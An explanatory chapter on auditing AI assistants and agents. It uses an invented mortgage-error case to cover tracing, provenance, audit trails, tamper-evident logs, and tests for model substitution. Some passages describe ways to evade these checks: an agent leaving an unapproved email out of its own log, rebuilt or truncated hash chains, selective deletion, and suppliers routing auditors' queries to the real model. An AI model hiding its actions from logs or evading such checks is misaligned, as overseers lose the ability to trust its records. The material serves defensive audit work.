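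Reasoning text is more useful as a lead for someone investigating an error. If the model's reasoning for the £216,000 answer had included "the customer has no debts", the investigator would start by checking the text that reached the model. If it had included "subtract £3,600 for the loan", she would start with the figures the model sent to the calculator.

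## Event logs that reconstruct one answer

An investigator can check a citation or a line of reasoning against the log only if the bank was saving one when the assistant answered. Engineers have a standard way to record such logs, called tracing, which they also use to find slow or broken steps in ordinary websites.

### How a trace works

When the customer's question arrives, the bank's software gives it a trace ID, a long number that identifies this one request. Each component that works on the question writes a record called a span, which carries the same number. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, describes spans in *Traces*. Each span has a name, its own ID, the ID of its "parent" (the step it belongs to), start and end times, and details such as a version number. It can also hold notes about moments during the step and a status that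 marks errors.

The parent IDs show how the steps fit together. The first span has no parent. The calculator's span has the model's span as its parent because the model called the calculator. The times provide a second check on this structure. In one of OpenTelemetry's examples, a request takes less than a millisecond, but one of its steps ends four hours later. This is almost certainly a typing error, and it is noticeable because the two records are linked.

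Components pass the trace ID along with the request, so one trace can include steps from different machines and companies. But each company has to pass on the ID and share its records, which the model's supplier may not do.

The error status is easy to misread because it marks only software failures, such as a server that couldn't respond. By default, a step that finishes without such a failure has no status. This includes a step where a calculator correctly multiplies the wrong numbers.

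### Finding the missing car loan

Here is a shortened log for the £216,000 answer. The values are invented. The request began at 14:02:07 on 3 March, and no step reported an error.

| Step | Part of | Seconds | Component | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.0–4.8 | Phone app 7.3 | "I earn £48,000 a year and pay £300 a month on a car loan. How much could I borrow?" | "You could borrow up to £216,000." |
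| 2 | Step 1 | 0.1–0.2 | Input filter 3.2, strict | The customer's question | "I earn £48,000 a year and pay [removed] on a car loan. How much could I borrow?" |
| 3 | Step 1 | 0.2–0.3 | Router 2.1 | Text from step 2 | Model "Large" |
| 4 | Step 1 | 0.3–0.7 | Policy search, March 2026 policies | "mortgage income multiple" | 2026 policy, page 3: income after debts × 4.5 |
| 5 | Step 1 | 0.7–4.6 | Model "Large", system prompt 14 | Text from step 2, passage from step 4 | "You could borrow up to £216,000." |
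| 6 | Step 5 | 2.1–2.2 | Calculator 5.0 | Income: 48,000. Monthly debts: blank | 216,000 |
| 7 | Step 1 | 4.6–4.7 | Output filter 1.8 | Draft from step 5 | No change |

The investigator works backwards from the wrong figure. The app displayed the model's draft, which the output filter hadn't changed, and the model had copied the figure from the calculator. The calculator multiplied correctly (48,000 × 4.5 = 216,000), but its debt field was blank, and it treats a blank as zero. The model couldn't have filled in the field because the amount was missing from its input. The £300 was in the input to step 2 but missing from that step's output.

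The log also rules out the fault behind the £177,600 answer, because the search returned the current policy with the right multiple.

After finding where the amount vanished, the bank still has to decide which component to change. The filter removed payment details, as documented. The model could have prompted the customer for the missing amount, and the calculator could have rejected the blank field. Changing the calculator is probably the best fix, because it would then also catch blanks with other causes.

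### What standard AI logs leave out

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets common names for the details of AI steps, so that an investigator can search logs from several suppliers in the same way. The record of a model call can include the model requested, the model that answered, why it stopped generating text and the number of tokens. The record of a search can include the collection searched and the documents found, and that of a tool call can include the tool's name, inputs and result.

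Several of these fields are recorded only if a developer turns them on. By default, monitoring software shouldn't save system prompts, users' messages or model outputs, because they are often large and sensitive. The search query, the documents found, and a tool's inputs and outputs are also optional. With the default settings, the bank's log would be missing almost everything in the last two columns of the table. An investigator could see that the calculator ran for a tenth of a second, but not that its debt field was blank.

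OpenTelemetry lets developers save no content, save it in the trace, or save it in a separate store and put only a reference in the trace. It recommends the separate store for live products that handle sensitive data or a lot of data. This would suit the bank, which could let engineers see timings and versions but allow only investigators to open customers' messages.

The optional fields don't cover everything either. The list of standard operations includes chat, retrieval and running a tool, but not routing or filtering, so the bank would have to define its own records for steps 2, 3 and 7. The basic record of a retrieved document is an ID and a relevance score, so if an employee overwrote this year's policy with last year's under the same ID, the log would not show the change.

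The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them as of 21 August. Field names may still change, so a bank that keeps logs for years should record which version of the conventions each log follows.

### Recording where a figure came from

A trace is arranged by time, which is convenient for finding a slow step. For tracing a figure's origin, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a different model in 2013, called PROV. Gil and Miles (2013), in *PROV Model Primer*, explain its three main parts:

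- An *entity* is a thing, such as a document, a chart or a dataset.
- An *activity* is something that happens over time, and it uses existing entities to produce new ones.
- An *agent* is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity. (The word is broader here than in "AI agent".)

In the example, a blogger named Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. The provenance record shows that Derek, working on behalf of a company called Chart Generators Inc, grouped a government dataset by region, using a list of regions, and then drew the chart from the result. Betty can therefore see that the error could be in the dataset, the list, the grouping or the drawing, and she knows whom to ask.

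The mortgage log fits the same model. The question without the £300 is an entity, and the filter's run at 14:02 is the activity that produced it from the customer's original question. The filter is an agent in this sense, acting on behalf of the bank that chose its strict setting. PROV can also treat each version of a document as a separate entity, linked to the document in general. That would help with the £177,600 answer, where it matters whether the calculation used "the lending policy" or specifically the 2025 edition.

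*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposed using such records to hold organisations responsible for automated decisions. The paper predates today's chatbots and discusses connected systems, such as the sensors and traffic displays of "smart cities". It defines decision provenance as exposing the chain of inputs to a decision, the nature of the decision, and its "flow-on effects". It calls for this information from both the design of a system and its operation.

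Once the bank has traced the error to the filter, it should also check what else the error affected. This step is easy to neglect because most investigations start with one complaint and work back to its cause. The assistant may have saved the £216,000 figure to the customer's file, where a loan officer could rely on it. The filter may also have removed other customers' debts from their calculations, and the bank can find these cases by searching for traces in which the filter removed an amount and the calculator then received a blank.

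Singh and colleagues observe that people usually lose sight of data when it moves from one organisation or software service to another. They also argue that legal questions are generally about who was involved and what happened to the data, and don't necessarily require knowledge of the system's inner workings. The mortgage case fits this argument, because the bank found the fault without examining the model. However, the paper sets out a concept and a research agenda, so it offers little evidence of how well companies would keep such records.

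### Adding approvals to the record

The log shows that the input filter was on its strict setting, but not who chose that setting or whether anyone had tested it with the calculator. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording such decisions alongside technical events. In one of its examples, also about a bank's mortgage assistant, a customer follows the assistant's guidance, and underwriters later tell her that the recommended mortgage doesn't suit her income. The bank needs to know which version was live and who approved it, but in many companies that information is scattered across configuration files, test records and emails.

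Their audit trail covers a model's training data, the choice of model, adaptation, testing, launch and everyday operation. It includes three kinds of human decision. An *approval* authorises something, such as a launch. A *risk waiver* allows an exception to a normal control, for a limited time or purpose. An *attestation* states that something is true, such as that the company has a licence for its data. Each record names the person responsible and gives the reason, the systems it applies to and any conditions.

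The bank's trail for the weeks before the complaint might look like this (the events are invented):

| Date | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January | Risk waiver | The head of digital products postpones testing of the whole assistant until 30 April, to meet the launch date |
| 2 February | Approval | The risk committee approves a launch to 5% of customers, with the filter on its standard setting |
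| 16 February | Configuration change | An engineer switches the filter to strict after a privacy complaint |
| 1 March | Rollout change | The product team opens the assistant to all customers, with no new approval |

The trail shows that the committee approved a different configuration for far fewer customers, and that a manager postponed the test most likely to reveal the problem. The bank should therefore fix its approval process as well as its calculator. With the trace alone, it might have treated the fault as only a technical problem with a filter.

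Ojewale and colleagues divide the system into three layers. The *capture* layer consists of emitters, small pieces of code attached to tools the company already uses. When an engineer changes a live setting, an emitter records the change automatically, while managers enter approvals and waivers themselves. The *store* layer keeps the events in an append-only file, where software adds new entries without changing old ones. Each entry also contains a code calculated from the previous entry (a hash chain), which makes later changes detectable. The *use* layer lets an auditor check the file, list the events for one product in order, compare two versions and export the evidence. The system can log these exports too, so there is a record of who looked at what.

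The design also works when companies won't share their full logs. The model's supplier could publish a signed reference to an entry in its own log, along with the model version and a fingerprint of the model file. The bank's auditor could then confirm which version the supplier had recorded without seeing how the supplier trained it.

The researchers built a small open-source Python library to show that the design works. It records the start, progress and test results of a training run, and adds an entry when someone registers a dataset. Managers enter the details of an approval, waiver or attestation through a command-line program. A web-server add-on records each request to a model, and a checking program finds the first altered entry.

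This shows that the parts can run and write to one file. The researchers didn't measure how much the library slows a product down, use it in a real company or ask auditors to investigate anything with it. They call the overhead modest because a developer has to add little code. They suggest studying how auditors use such records and whether people behave differently when the records exist.

The prototype also couldn't have found the missing £300. Its web add-on saves only fingerprints of the question and answer, with an optional short preview, and the library has no built-in way to log searches or tool calls. The bank would need both traces and an audit trail, with a shared ID linking each trace to its configuration in the audit trail. It would also depend on managers giving honest reasons, because the software can require a reason but can't verify that "low risk" was a considered judgment.

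### Logs for AI agents

If the bank turns its assistant into an AI agent that can submit mortgage applications and order property valuations from another company, a mistake could lead to an unwanted application as well as a wrong figure. The log then has to record what the agent did, on whose behalf, and whether it had permission.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines records for creating an agent and for calling one, with fields for its name, ID and version. If the mortgage agent calls the valuation company's agent, the second agent's record can have the first agent's record as its parent. If the valuation company starts work the next day in a separate trace, a link can connect the two traces. But the standard fields for a tool call don't include the permission behind it, so the bank would have to add a field for it. A useful entry might record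 that the agent ordered one valuation for this customer at 14:09, under a permission she gave at 14:05 for valuations costing up to £400, valid until midnight.

Guidance that came out of an international meeting of researchers, companies and officials in Singapore in May 2026 divides up the work of keeping such logs:

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Developer of the agent | Record inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning text, and give users a way to see what the agent did for them |
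| Deployer | Adapt the logging to its own use, protect the logs from tampering, and set up alerts |
| Operator of the software that coordinates several agents | Keep the records consistent across agents and companies |

The same guidance also covers identity and permissions. Model developers should signal material changes to a model, such as further training. Agent developers should build in proof of who authorised an agent and for what. The deployer has to manage those credentials, including when an agent or its model changes.

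The bank would have the first two sets of duties if it built the agent itself. The third is harder to assign, because two companies' agents might deal with each other directly, without shared software to coordinate them. The bank's contract with the valuation company would then need to specify a common ID and what each company records. The guidance acknowledges that practices for systems with several agents are less mature than those for single agents.

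Reasoning text in these logs also needs a clear label, so that an investigator can distinguish between the record that the model ordered a valuation and its explanation for doing so.

### The cost of keeping everything

Storage is cheaper than it might seem. Suppose a large bank handles a million requests a day, each request produces 20 events, and each event takes up 2 kilobytes:

1,000,000 × 20 × 2 kilobytes = 40 gigabytes a day

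40 gigabytes × 180 days = 7.2 terabytes

A single large hard drive can hold that much. Backups and fast searchable storage would cost the bank more, but the cost of disks alone is a poor reason not to keep a log.

One of the Claude system prompts described earlier has 102,000 characters, or about 102 kilobytes. Saving a prompt of that length with every request would add about 18 terabytes over the 180 days, more than twice the size of the rest of the log. The bank can instead save each version of the prompt once and record only the version number with each request. Text that differs between customers, such as an inserted name, still has to go in the individual log.

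Many companies save money by keeping only a sample of traces. A 1% sample is enough to estimate how often the assistant uses the calculator, but it has a 99% chance of missing the trace for a particular complaint. Keeping every trace with an error would not help in the mortgage case, because no step reported an error. A bank that wants to sample could keep all traces in which the assistant quoted a sum of money and discard most traces of questions about opening hours.

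Searching the log may cost more than storing it. After 180 days, the bank in this example would have 3.6 billion events to search. Ojewale and colleagues call for tools that can automatically summarise records and pick out unusual ones.

### Privacy and the ChatGPT logs

A log detailed enough to explain a mortgage answer also contains the customer's income and debts. Other people may want that information, including criminals, the bank's marketing staff, and opponents in a lawsuit that has nothing to do with her.

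In the copyright case that The New York Times and other newspapers brought against OpenAI, the newspapers asked for users' conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. According to *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, they first sought 120 million conversations, and OpenAI negotiated the number down to 20 million. It argued that retrieving and anonymising the logs would be a technical burden and raise privacy concerns. OpenAI supplied the sample in December 2025, but with so much text removed that the court reportedly considered it "unusable".

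The court had also ordered OpenAI to preserve data. In July 2026 the newspapers asked the judge to sanction the company, alleging that it had deleted billions of ChatGPT's outputs despite that order (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting its users (24matins, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*, 2026). In early November the newspapers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright dispute (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

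Whoever is right about the deletions, the people who wrote these conversations had no part in the lawsuit. A company can promise customers to delete their chats after a month, but a court can require it to keep them. The dispute also shows that redacting logs well is hard, since removing too much can make them useless as evidence. Сизов reports that an OpenAI engineer testified that the company had already built a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations for its own use before the newspapers sued, so the dispute doesn't prove that anonymising at this scale is impractical.

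The surest protection is to collect less data, a principle called data minimisation. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping as little personal content as possible and preferring metadata, such as times and versions, to the text itself. This is sensible for most requests, but metadata wouldn't have revealed the missing loan. The bank could keep the figures that affect a calculation and replace the customer's name and account number with a code. A separate file that few employees can open would link the code to her.

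Redaction can also hide the fault an investigator is looking for. Suppose the bank cleans its logs with the same filter it uses on customers' questions. The log entries for steps 1 and 2 would then both read "pay [removed] on a car loan", and nobody could tell whether the amount was removed before the question reached the model or only when the bank saved the log. To avoid this, the bank could record whether an amount was present at each step without recording the amount itself. If the log read "debt amount present" before the filter and "debt amount absent" after it, an investigator would know that the filter had removed the amount before the question reached the model.

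Time limits reduce the risk further. The bank might keep the full text for six months and the versions and approvals for several years, subject to any legal minimum. If a customer complains, the bank should immediately exempt her trace from deletion. Six months may still be too short for a mortgage, because a customer might not discover a mistake until a purchase falls through. The bank could give her a copy of the figures behind its answer when it answers her, so that she still has evidence for a complaint after the bank deletes its copy.

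The bank also has to protect any logs it keeps. Google's guidance on AI agents warns that attackers can target them. Ojewale and colleagues add that companies shouldn't use logs as an excuse to monitor their workers or customers, and that access to the logs should also be recorded.

### Why a complete log doesn't allow an exact replay

Even if the bank has recorded every input and output, it may not be able to get the same answer from the assistant again. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random. Some services let developers set a seed, a number that controls the random choices, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result. Small differences in how computers round numbers can also change the choice of a token, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

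The supplier may also have changed or retired the model since then. If the calculator looks up the current interest rate, it will use today's rate unless the bank saved the old one.

The bank can still repeat some steps exactly. With the same version, settings and input, the calculator should give the same output, and so should the input filter if it works by fixed rules. For the model, the bank can use repeated trials, such as running the customer's question 50 times with the filter on strict and 50 times with it on standard. If the answer was £216,000 in 48 of the strict runs and none of the standard runs, the bank could be confident that the filter setting caused the error, even if no reply matched the original word for word.

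Repeating an AI agent's work is riskier, because a second run could submit a second mortgage application. Engineers can connect the agent to a test system that returns the results saved in the log instead of contacting real companies. This works as long as the agent makes the same requests as before. If it requests a valuation of a different property, the log has no result to return.

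## Checking that a record is complete and unaltered

According to the bank's log, the £216,000 answer was wrong because the input filter deleted the customer's car loan. The security firm that makes the filter may not accept this, since the bank kept the log and could have edited it after the complaint. An auditor who has to settle the matter needs to know:

- whether anyone changed the log afterwards
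- whether the log leaves anything out
- whether its entries were true when the software wrote them
- whether the model it names really wrote the answer

A log needs separate checks for later changes, omissions and false entries, because it can pass any one of them and fail the others. Cryptography is very good at detecting later changes, but it is much less effective against omissions and almost no help with false entries.

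### Detecting changes with a hash chain

The fingerprints in the bank's inventory are hashes, which software calculates with a hash function. One common function, SHA-256, produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any length, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

A hash chain uses this to link the entries in a log:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the entry before it, || joins the two end to end, and H is the hash function. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry.

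Suppose an employee wants to hide the bank's choice of the strict filter setting, so she changes "strict" to "standard" in entry 2 of the log. The hash stored with entry 2 no longer matches its text. If she replaces that hash, entry 3 stops matching, because its hash depends on the old one. She then has to recalculate the hash of every entry from there to the end of the log, including those for later customers. The chain stops someone who can edit only a few entries from hiding a change, but someone who controls the whole file can rebuild the chain with a program in minutes.

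*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) applies hash chains to AI systems with a small Python library. The library sorts log entries into six types, including searches, model outputs, decisions and human sign-offs. It links each entry to the ones it relied on, so a reviewer can list the evidence behind a conclusion. For a confidential document, the log can store only the hash, which is enough to show later which version the system used.

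Nakrani tested the library by editing a field, swapping two entries, deleting an entry or inserting a forged one, 500 times each. The library detected all 2,000 changes. As he points out, this follows from how a hash chain works, so the tests confirm only that the code is correct. The timings are more informative. Recording took about 22 microseconds per entry, and checking a log of 100,000 entries took 1.21 seconds. At similar speeds, a bank with 20 million entries a day would need less than 15 minutes of processor time a day to record them, and about 12 hours to check 180 days of logs.

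AuditWeave assumes that the software recorded events accurately. It also can't detect a completely rebuilt chain, a problem Nakrani leaves to future work. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes another gap, which affects any hash chain. If someone removes the newest entries, the rest of the chain still passes verification because no later hash depends on the removed entries.

### Merkle trees and outside publication

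The bank can close both gaps by giving someone else a copy of the latest hash. If it sends that hash to its auditor every midnight, a chain that an employee rebuilt or shortened the next day won't match the auditor's copy. But to check one customer's entry this way, the auditor would have to read and hash many other customers' entries, which a Merkle tree avoids.

To build the tree, software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains, called the root. With four entries A, B, C and D, the steps are:

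1. Hash the entries to get H(A), H(B), H(C) and H(D).
2. Hash the first pair to get H(AB) and the second pair to get H(CD).
3. Hash those two together to get the root.

The bank publishes only the root. To prove later that entry C was in the log, it gives the auditor C, H(D) and H(AB), but not A, B or D. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with H(D) to get H(CD), combines that with H(AB), and compares the answer with the published root.

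Each round halves the number of hashes, so a million entries need about 20 rounds (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A proof for one entry therefore contains about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 640 bytes.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists places to publish such hashes, including trusted timestamping services, blockchains, and public logs like the ones that record websites' security certificates. It warns that if the operator also runs the place of publication, everyone still has to trust the operator. A single bank could use an auditor's server instead of a blockchain, as long as nobody at the bank can change what is on it. The bank can alter an entry freely until it publishes the next root. If it published at midnight, the entries for the 14:02 answer would be open to change for about ten hours.

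| What someone does | Hash chain alone | With a root published outside |
|---|---|---|
| Edits, swaps or deletes entries in the middle | Detected | Detected |
| Edits an entry and rebuilds the rest of the chain | Missed | Detected, if the edit came after publication |
| Removes the newest entries | Missed | Detected, if the removal came after publication |
| Never records an event | Missed | Missed |
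| Records something false | Missed | Missed |

### Finding what the log leaves out

Hashing cannot reveal that an entry was never written. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines a hash chain, Merkle proofs and outside publication, but explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no test of a log alone can establish that the log is complete. If an AI agent sends two approved emails in a month and a third without approval, but leaves the third out of its log, the log will be identical to one from a month in which it sent only the first two. The signatures and hashes are valid in both cases. The auditor therefore needs a record that the agent and its operators don't write, such as the mail server's. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the log kept by the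 agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

Entries can also disappear by accident. Shaw tested a system that decides whether an AI agent's tool calls may go ahead. In one version, the database confirmed that a decision was saved before writing it to disk. Over five crashes, the system lost seven decisions that it had already sent out, yet every hash chain still passed verification. Shaw found the losses only because the program requesting the decisions kept its own list.

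The normal version saves each decision before sending it, and sends nothing if it can't save. Shaw tested it in 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, and every decision that reached the asking program was in the log. Saving first limits speed, and one customer organisation could get a median of about 58 decisions a second on the laptop he used. A bank with a million requests a day averages about 12 a second, but it would exceed that limit if it waited for all 20 log entries per request. It could instead wait only for the entry containing the final figure.

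Numbering the entries helps too. If the log contains requests 41, 42 and 44, someone has to account for 43. This works only if the software assigns the number before the entry can go missing and every request passes through the counter. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, simulated both conditions. When entries went missing one at a time, the range estimated from gaps in the numbers contained the true count of actions 94% of the time. When 5% of actions bypassed the counter, the range almost never contained it.

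### Comparing the log with customers' receipts

The bank could send each customer a signed receipt with her request number and the hash of the log entry. An auditor could then collect receipts and ask the bank for the matching entries, each with its Merkle proof. The signature prevents customers from inventing receipts and the bank from denying that it issued them.

The auditor doesn't need many. Suppose the bank has lost 1% of its entries at random. Each receipt has a 99% chance of matching an entry that is still there, so the chance that 300 independent receipts reveal at least one gap is:

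1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95%

If all 300 match, the auditor can be fairly confident that random losses are below about 1%. She can't conclude that nothing is missing.

This calculation fails if somebody chose which entries to remove. If the bank deleted the 100 most embarrassing answers from a log of a million, 300 random receipts would have only a 3% chance of including one of them. If the bank knows which customers kept their receipts and deletes only other people's entries, the chance is zero. The receipts also need to be independent. If they all come from one morning, they can't be used to detect entries lost on an afternoon when the log server was down.

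An auditor who suspects that deletions are concentrated in one group of customers can sample receipts from that group. If all 100 deletions fall among 2,000 customers who mentioned a loan, they make up 5% of the group, and checking 60 of its receipts gives a 95% chance of finding at least one deletion. But she has to guess the right group. Sending every customer a receipt automatically is a better defence, because the bank then can't tell which receipts will reach the auditor.

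A log operator can keep every record and still hand over only some of them. *Notarized Agents* (2026) gives the example of an operator that returns ten matching records when twenty exist, and each of the ten passes every check. Sending copies to several independent logs makes such omissions harder, because all the operators would have to withhold the same records.

### Estimating losses from several incomplete logs

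Sometimes nobody has receipts, but several systems each kept a partial log. Theodoro uses capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, to estimate how many actions are missing from all the logs. Suppose the bank's log has 900 of an agent's actions, the valuation company's has 800, and 720 appear in both. The bank's log has 90% of the actions in the valuation company's log (720 ÷ 800). If it has the same share of all actions, the agent took 900 ÷ 0.9 = 1,000 actions. The two logs together contain 980 different actions, so about 20 appear in neither.

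Theodoro tested this on a working system by repeatedly shutting down the programs that carried the log data. In 269 of 277 usable runs, the method's 95% range contained the true number of actions. He excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their data. Counting them as failures lowers the success rate to about 90%, which is too close to his pass mark to count as a success. The method also depended heavily on a record of the databases' final state, which shows what the actions changed. With only the two activity logs, the range contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs.

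This method has the same weakness as receipts. In one simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final-state record didn't capture. The estimate was then right only 19% of the time, but its range was barely wider, so a reader would have had no warning. The method therefore suits accidental losses, and even then the auditor has to understand why entries went missing.

### False entries

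A complete and unaltered log can still mislead an auditor. In Shaw's tests, the log included 287 decisions that never reached the program that requested them and 4,548 that arrived after it had stopped waiting. An auditor who assumed that every action marked "allowed" was carried out would have counted actions that may never have happened.

An entry can also be accurate but omit important information. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records a call to a database but not the query or the result. Similarly, the bank's log would leave out the calculator's inputs under the default settings.

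The best check on a false entry is a record of the same event kept by someone with no reason to repeat the mistake. Zhao gives the fictional example of a law firm that says a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log shows that someone clicked "confirm" in the chat window, and the mail server shows that the email went out. But the server that issues formal approvals has no record of an approval for it. If that server's records are complete, this email disproves the firm's claim. To support the claim, the firm would have to match every email the agent sent outside the firm to an approval.

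The mortgage log has some built-in checks of this kind. The customer knows what she typed, and the bank can run the calculator again with the recorded inputs. It can't do the same for the entry listing "Large" as the model that wrote the answer, because the model runs on the supplier's computers and the bank only records the name it receives.

### Testing which model answered

A supplier could save money by answering with a smaller model than the one it advertises, or with a compressed copy of that model. Asking the model what it is does little to detect this. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models often gave the correct name of their model family, but gave reliable details, such as their size, less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction could also make them identify themselves as another company's model.

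Statistical tests compare a supplier's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced one such test, Model Equality Testing, in 2024, and researchers still use it as a baseline. It measures how much two sets of answers differ, then shuffles the answers between the sets many times to estimate how often chance produces a difference that large. Cai and colleagues showed that a supplier could easily get around the test. It did no better than chance when a compressed copy of the model produced only 20% of the answers.

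Some unofficial resellers seem to substitute one model for another. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, checked 24 model services from three resellers that offer access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without the makers' regional restrictions. Eleven of the 24 failed an identity test that compares answers to chosen questions. One service sold as GPT-4o-mini answered more like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

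When Zhang and colleagues tried the identity test on models they controlled, it missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of services running the advertised model. Model Equality Testing missed 19% of substitutions. The researchers therefore treat a match with another model as evidence, not proof. They chose three popular resellers out of 17, so the results don't show how common substitution is elsewhere or whether official suppliers do it.

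Newer tests are cheap. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one based on asking a model many times to pick a random number. A model chooses some numbers far more often than others, and the most frequent choices differ between models. The test asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the pattern of answers with a stored pattern from the real model. Miao, Huang and colleagues tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another, and nearly all produced a clearly different pattern. For the four models they costed, the 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time.

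The main drawback is that harmless changes can look like substitution. When the model stayed the same but its instructions or settings changed substantially, the test rejected GPT-6 Sol every time. The test can show that something changed, but not whether it was the model, the prompt or a setting.

The test also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. A reseller's customer can compare against the model maker's own service. The mortgage bank buys directly from the maker, so if the model is secret, the bank has no independent copy to compare against. The bank could still record the model's pattern while testing the assistant and repeat the test every week. That would catch many changes behind a moving alias, but it couldn't show that the model was "Large" in the first place.

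### When only some answers come from a substitute

A supplier that wants to avoid detection can substitute a cheaper model for only a fraction of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a way to detect this for models with public weights. The auditor runs the claimed model on her own computer and scores how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. An honest supplier's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first corrects for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still have unusually high scores.

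With 200 requests and a tenth of the answers swapped, API-TAIL caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Two older tests, including Model Equality Testing, caught none when the researchers held them to the same limit on false alarms. On 26 honest services, API-TAIL raised a false alarm in at most 7% of audits. But its detection rate for one substitute, an earlier version of the claimed model served by the developer's own platform, depended on how the auditor sent requests. When a quarter of the answers came from this substitute, API-TAIL caught it 78% of the time with short answers and fixed settings, but only 7% of the time with longer answers and the supplier's default settings. The lower detection rate is worrying because ordinary users send requests that way and a supplier could easily have an older version available.

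*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of requests an auditor needs:

m = ln(1/δ) ÷ (ε × q)

Here ε is the share of requests sent to the substitute, q is the chance that one answer from the substitute reveals the swap, and δ is the risk of missing the substitution entirely. In one experiment with a compressed copy, a well-chosen question gave q = 0.42. If a tenth of requests are swapped and the auditor accepts a 5% risk of missing it, about 72 requests are needed. A poorly chosen question gave q = 0.06, barely above the false-alarm rate, so it was of little use. The same rule applies to customers' receipts. Checking a receipt always reveals a missing entry, so q = 1, and detecting a 1% loss at the same risk takes ln(20) ÷ 0.01, or about 300 receipts.

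These tests also have the same weakness as receipts. A supplier that recognises the auditor's questions can send them to the real model and everyone else's to the cheap one. Two hundred and fifty requests to pick a random number would be easy to spot. The auditor can make her questions harder to recognise by mixing them with ordinary traffic or, if privacy rules allow, by using real customers' questions.

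### Trusted hardware and proofs of computation

Instead of judging a model by its answers, the bank could ask for evidence from the computer that ran it. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner can't secretly read or alter. Checking a model this way, known as attestation, takes three steps:

1. The processor loads the model and its software into the protected area and hashes them.
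2. It signs the hashes with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
3. The bank compares the hashes with published ones for the model and software it is paying for.

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown from protection on one Nvidia H100 chip running a small Llama model. With a single request, the protected version was about 15% slower overall. With 64 requests at once, it produced about 3% less text per second, though users waited 16% longer for the first word. Suppliers that handle many requests at once could probably accept this.

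The bank would be trusting the chip's manufacturer instead of the model company. It would also need somebody to examine the software and publish the correct hashes. The evidence covers only what happens inside the protected area, so a router outside it could still send the customer's question to another machine. To prevent this, the supplier would have to attach evidence to each answer.

Suppliers don't currently offer this check. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon dated May 2026. None of them let customers check a model this way through its ordinary API, although Google and Amazon already rent out protected computers. Ansari attributes the gap to product decisions, not missing technology.

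A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip. The supplier publishes a code that commits it to one set of model weights. It then sends a mathematical proof with each answer, showing that those weights produced the answer from the given input. The bank can check the proof without seeing the weights. Researchers have done this for small models, but Ansari reports that producing the proofs for the largest ones takes orders of magnitude more time and computing power than is practical for a commercial service. He estimates that the method is roughly five to ten years away, as are certificates that tie each answer to its input, model and hardware.

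Even a perfect proof would cover only the model's calculation. In the £216,000 case, it would confirm that "Large" wrote the answer, but the car loan was already missing from the question "Large" received.

### How ready these methods are

Ansari rates 20 methods for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI systems in use. Fifteen have a commercial technical basis today, meaning that a major supplier sells the underlying technology. A method can have this basis without being good enough for an auditor to rely on. For example, the 15 include logs of a model's citations, which the model writes itself.

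He then asks how well each of the 20 methods works when the organisation running the AI system is dishonest. He rates nine adequate against an organisation with few resources, but only two against one with moderate resources: hardware attestation and signed records of tool calls. Against a state-level organisation, he rates 17 inadequate and three partially protective, mainly because a government can run models on its own computers, where suppliers can't meter, filter or log their use.

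The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. Ansari is the only author, and a second person independently rated the readiness of seven of the 20 methods. They agreed on five, and the second rater was more cautious about the other two. The second rater didn't assess how the methods perform against dishonest deployers. The conclusion about governments is still convincing, because it depends more on who controls the computers than on small differences between ratings. The counts of nine and two are less certain, and another expert could reasonably reach different numbers.

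## What the law requires companies to record and disclose

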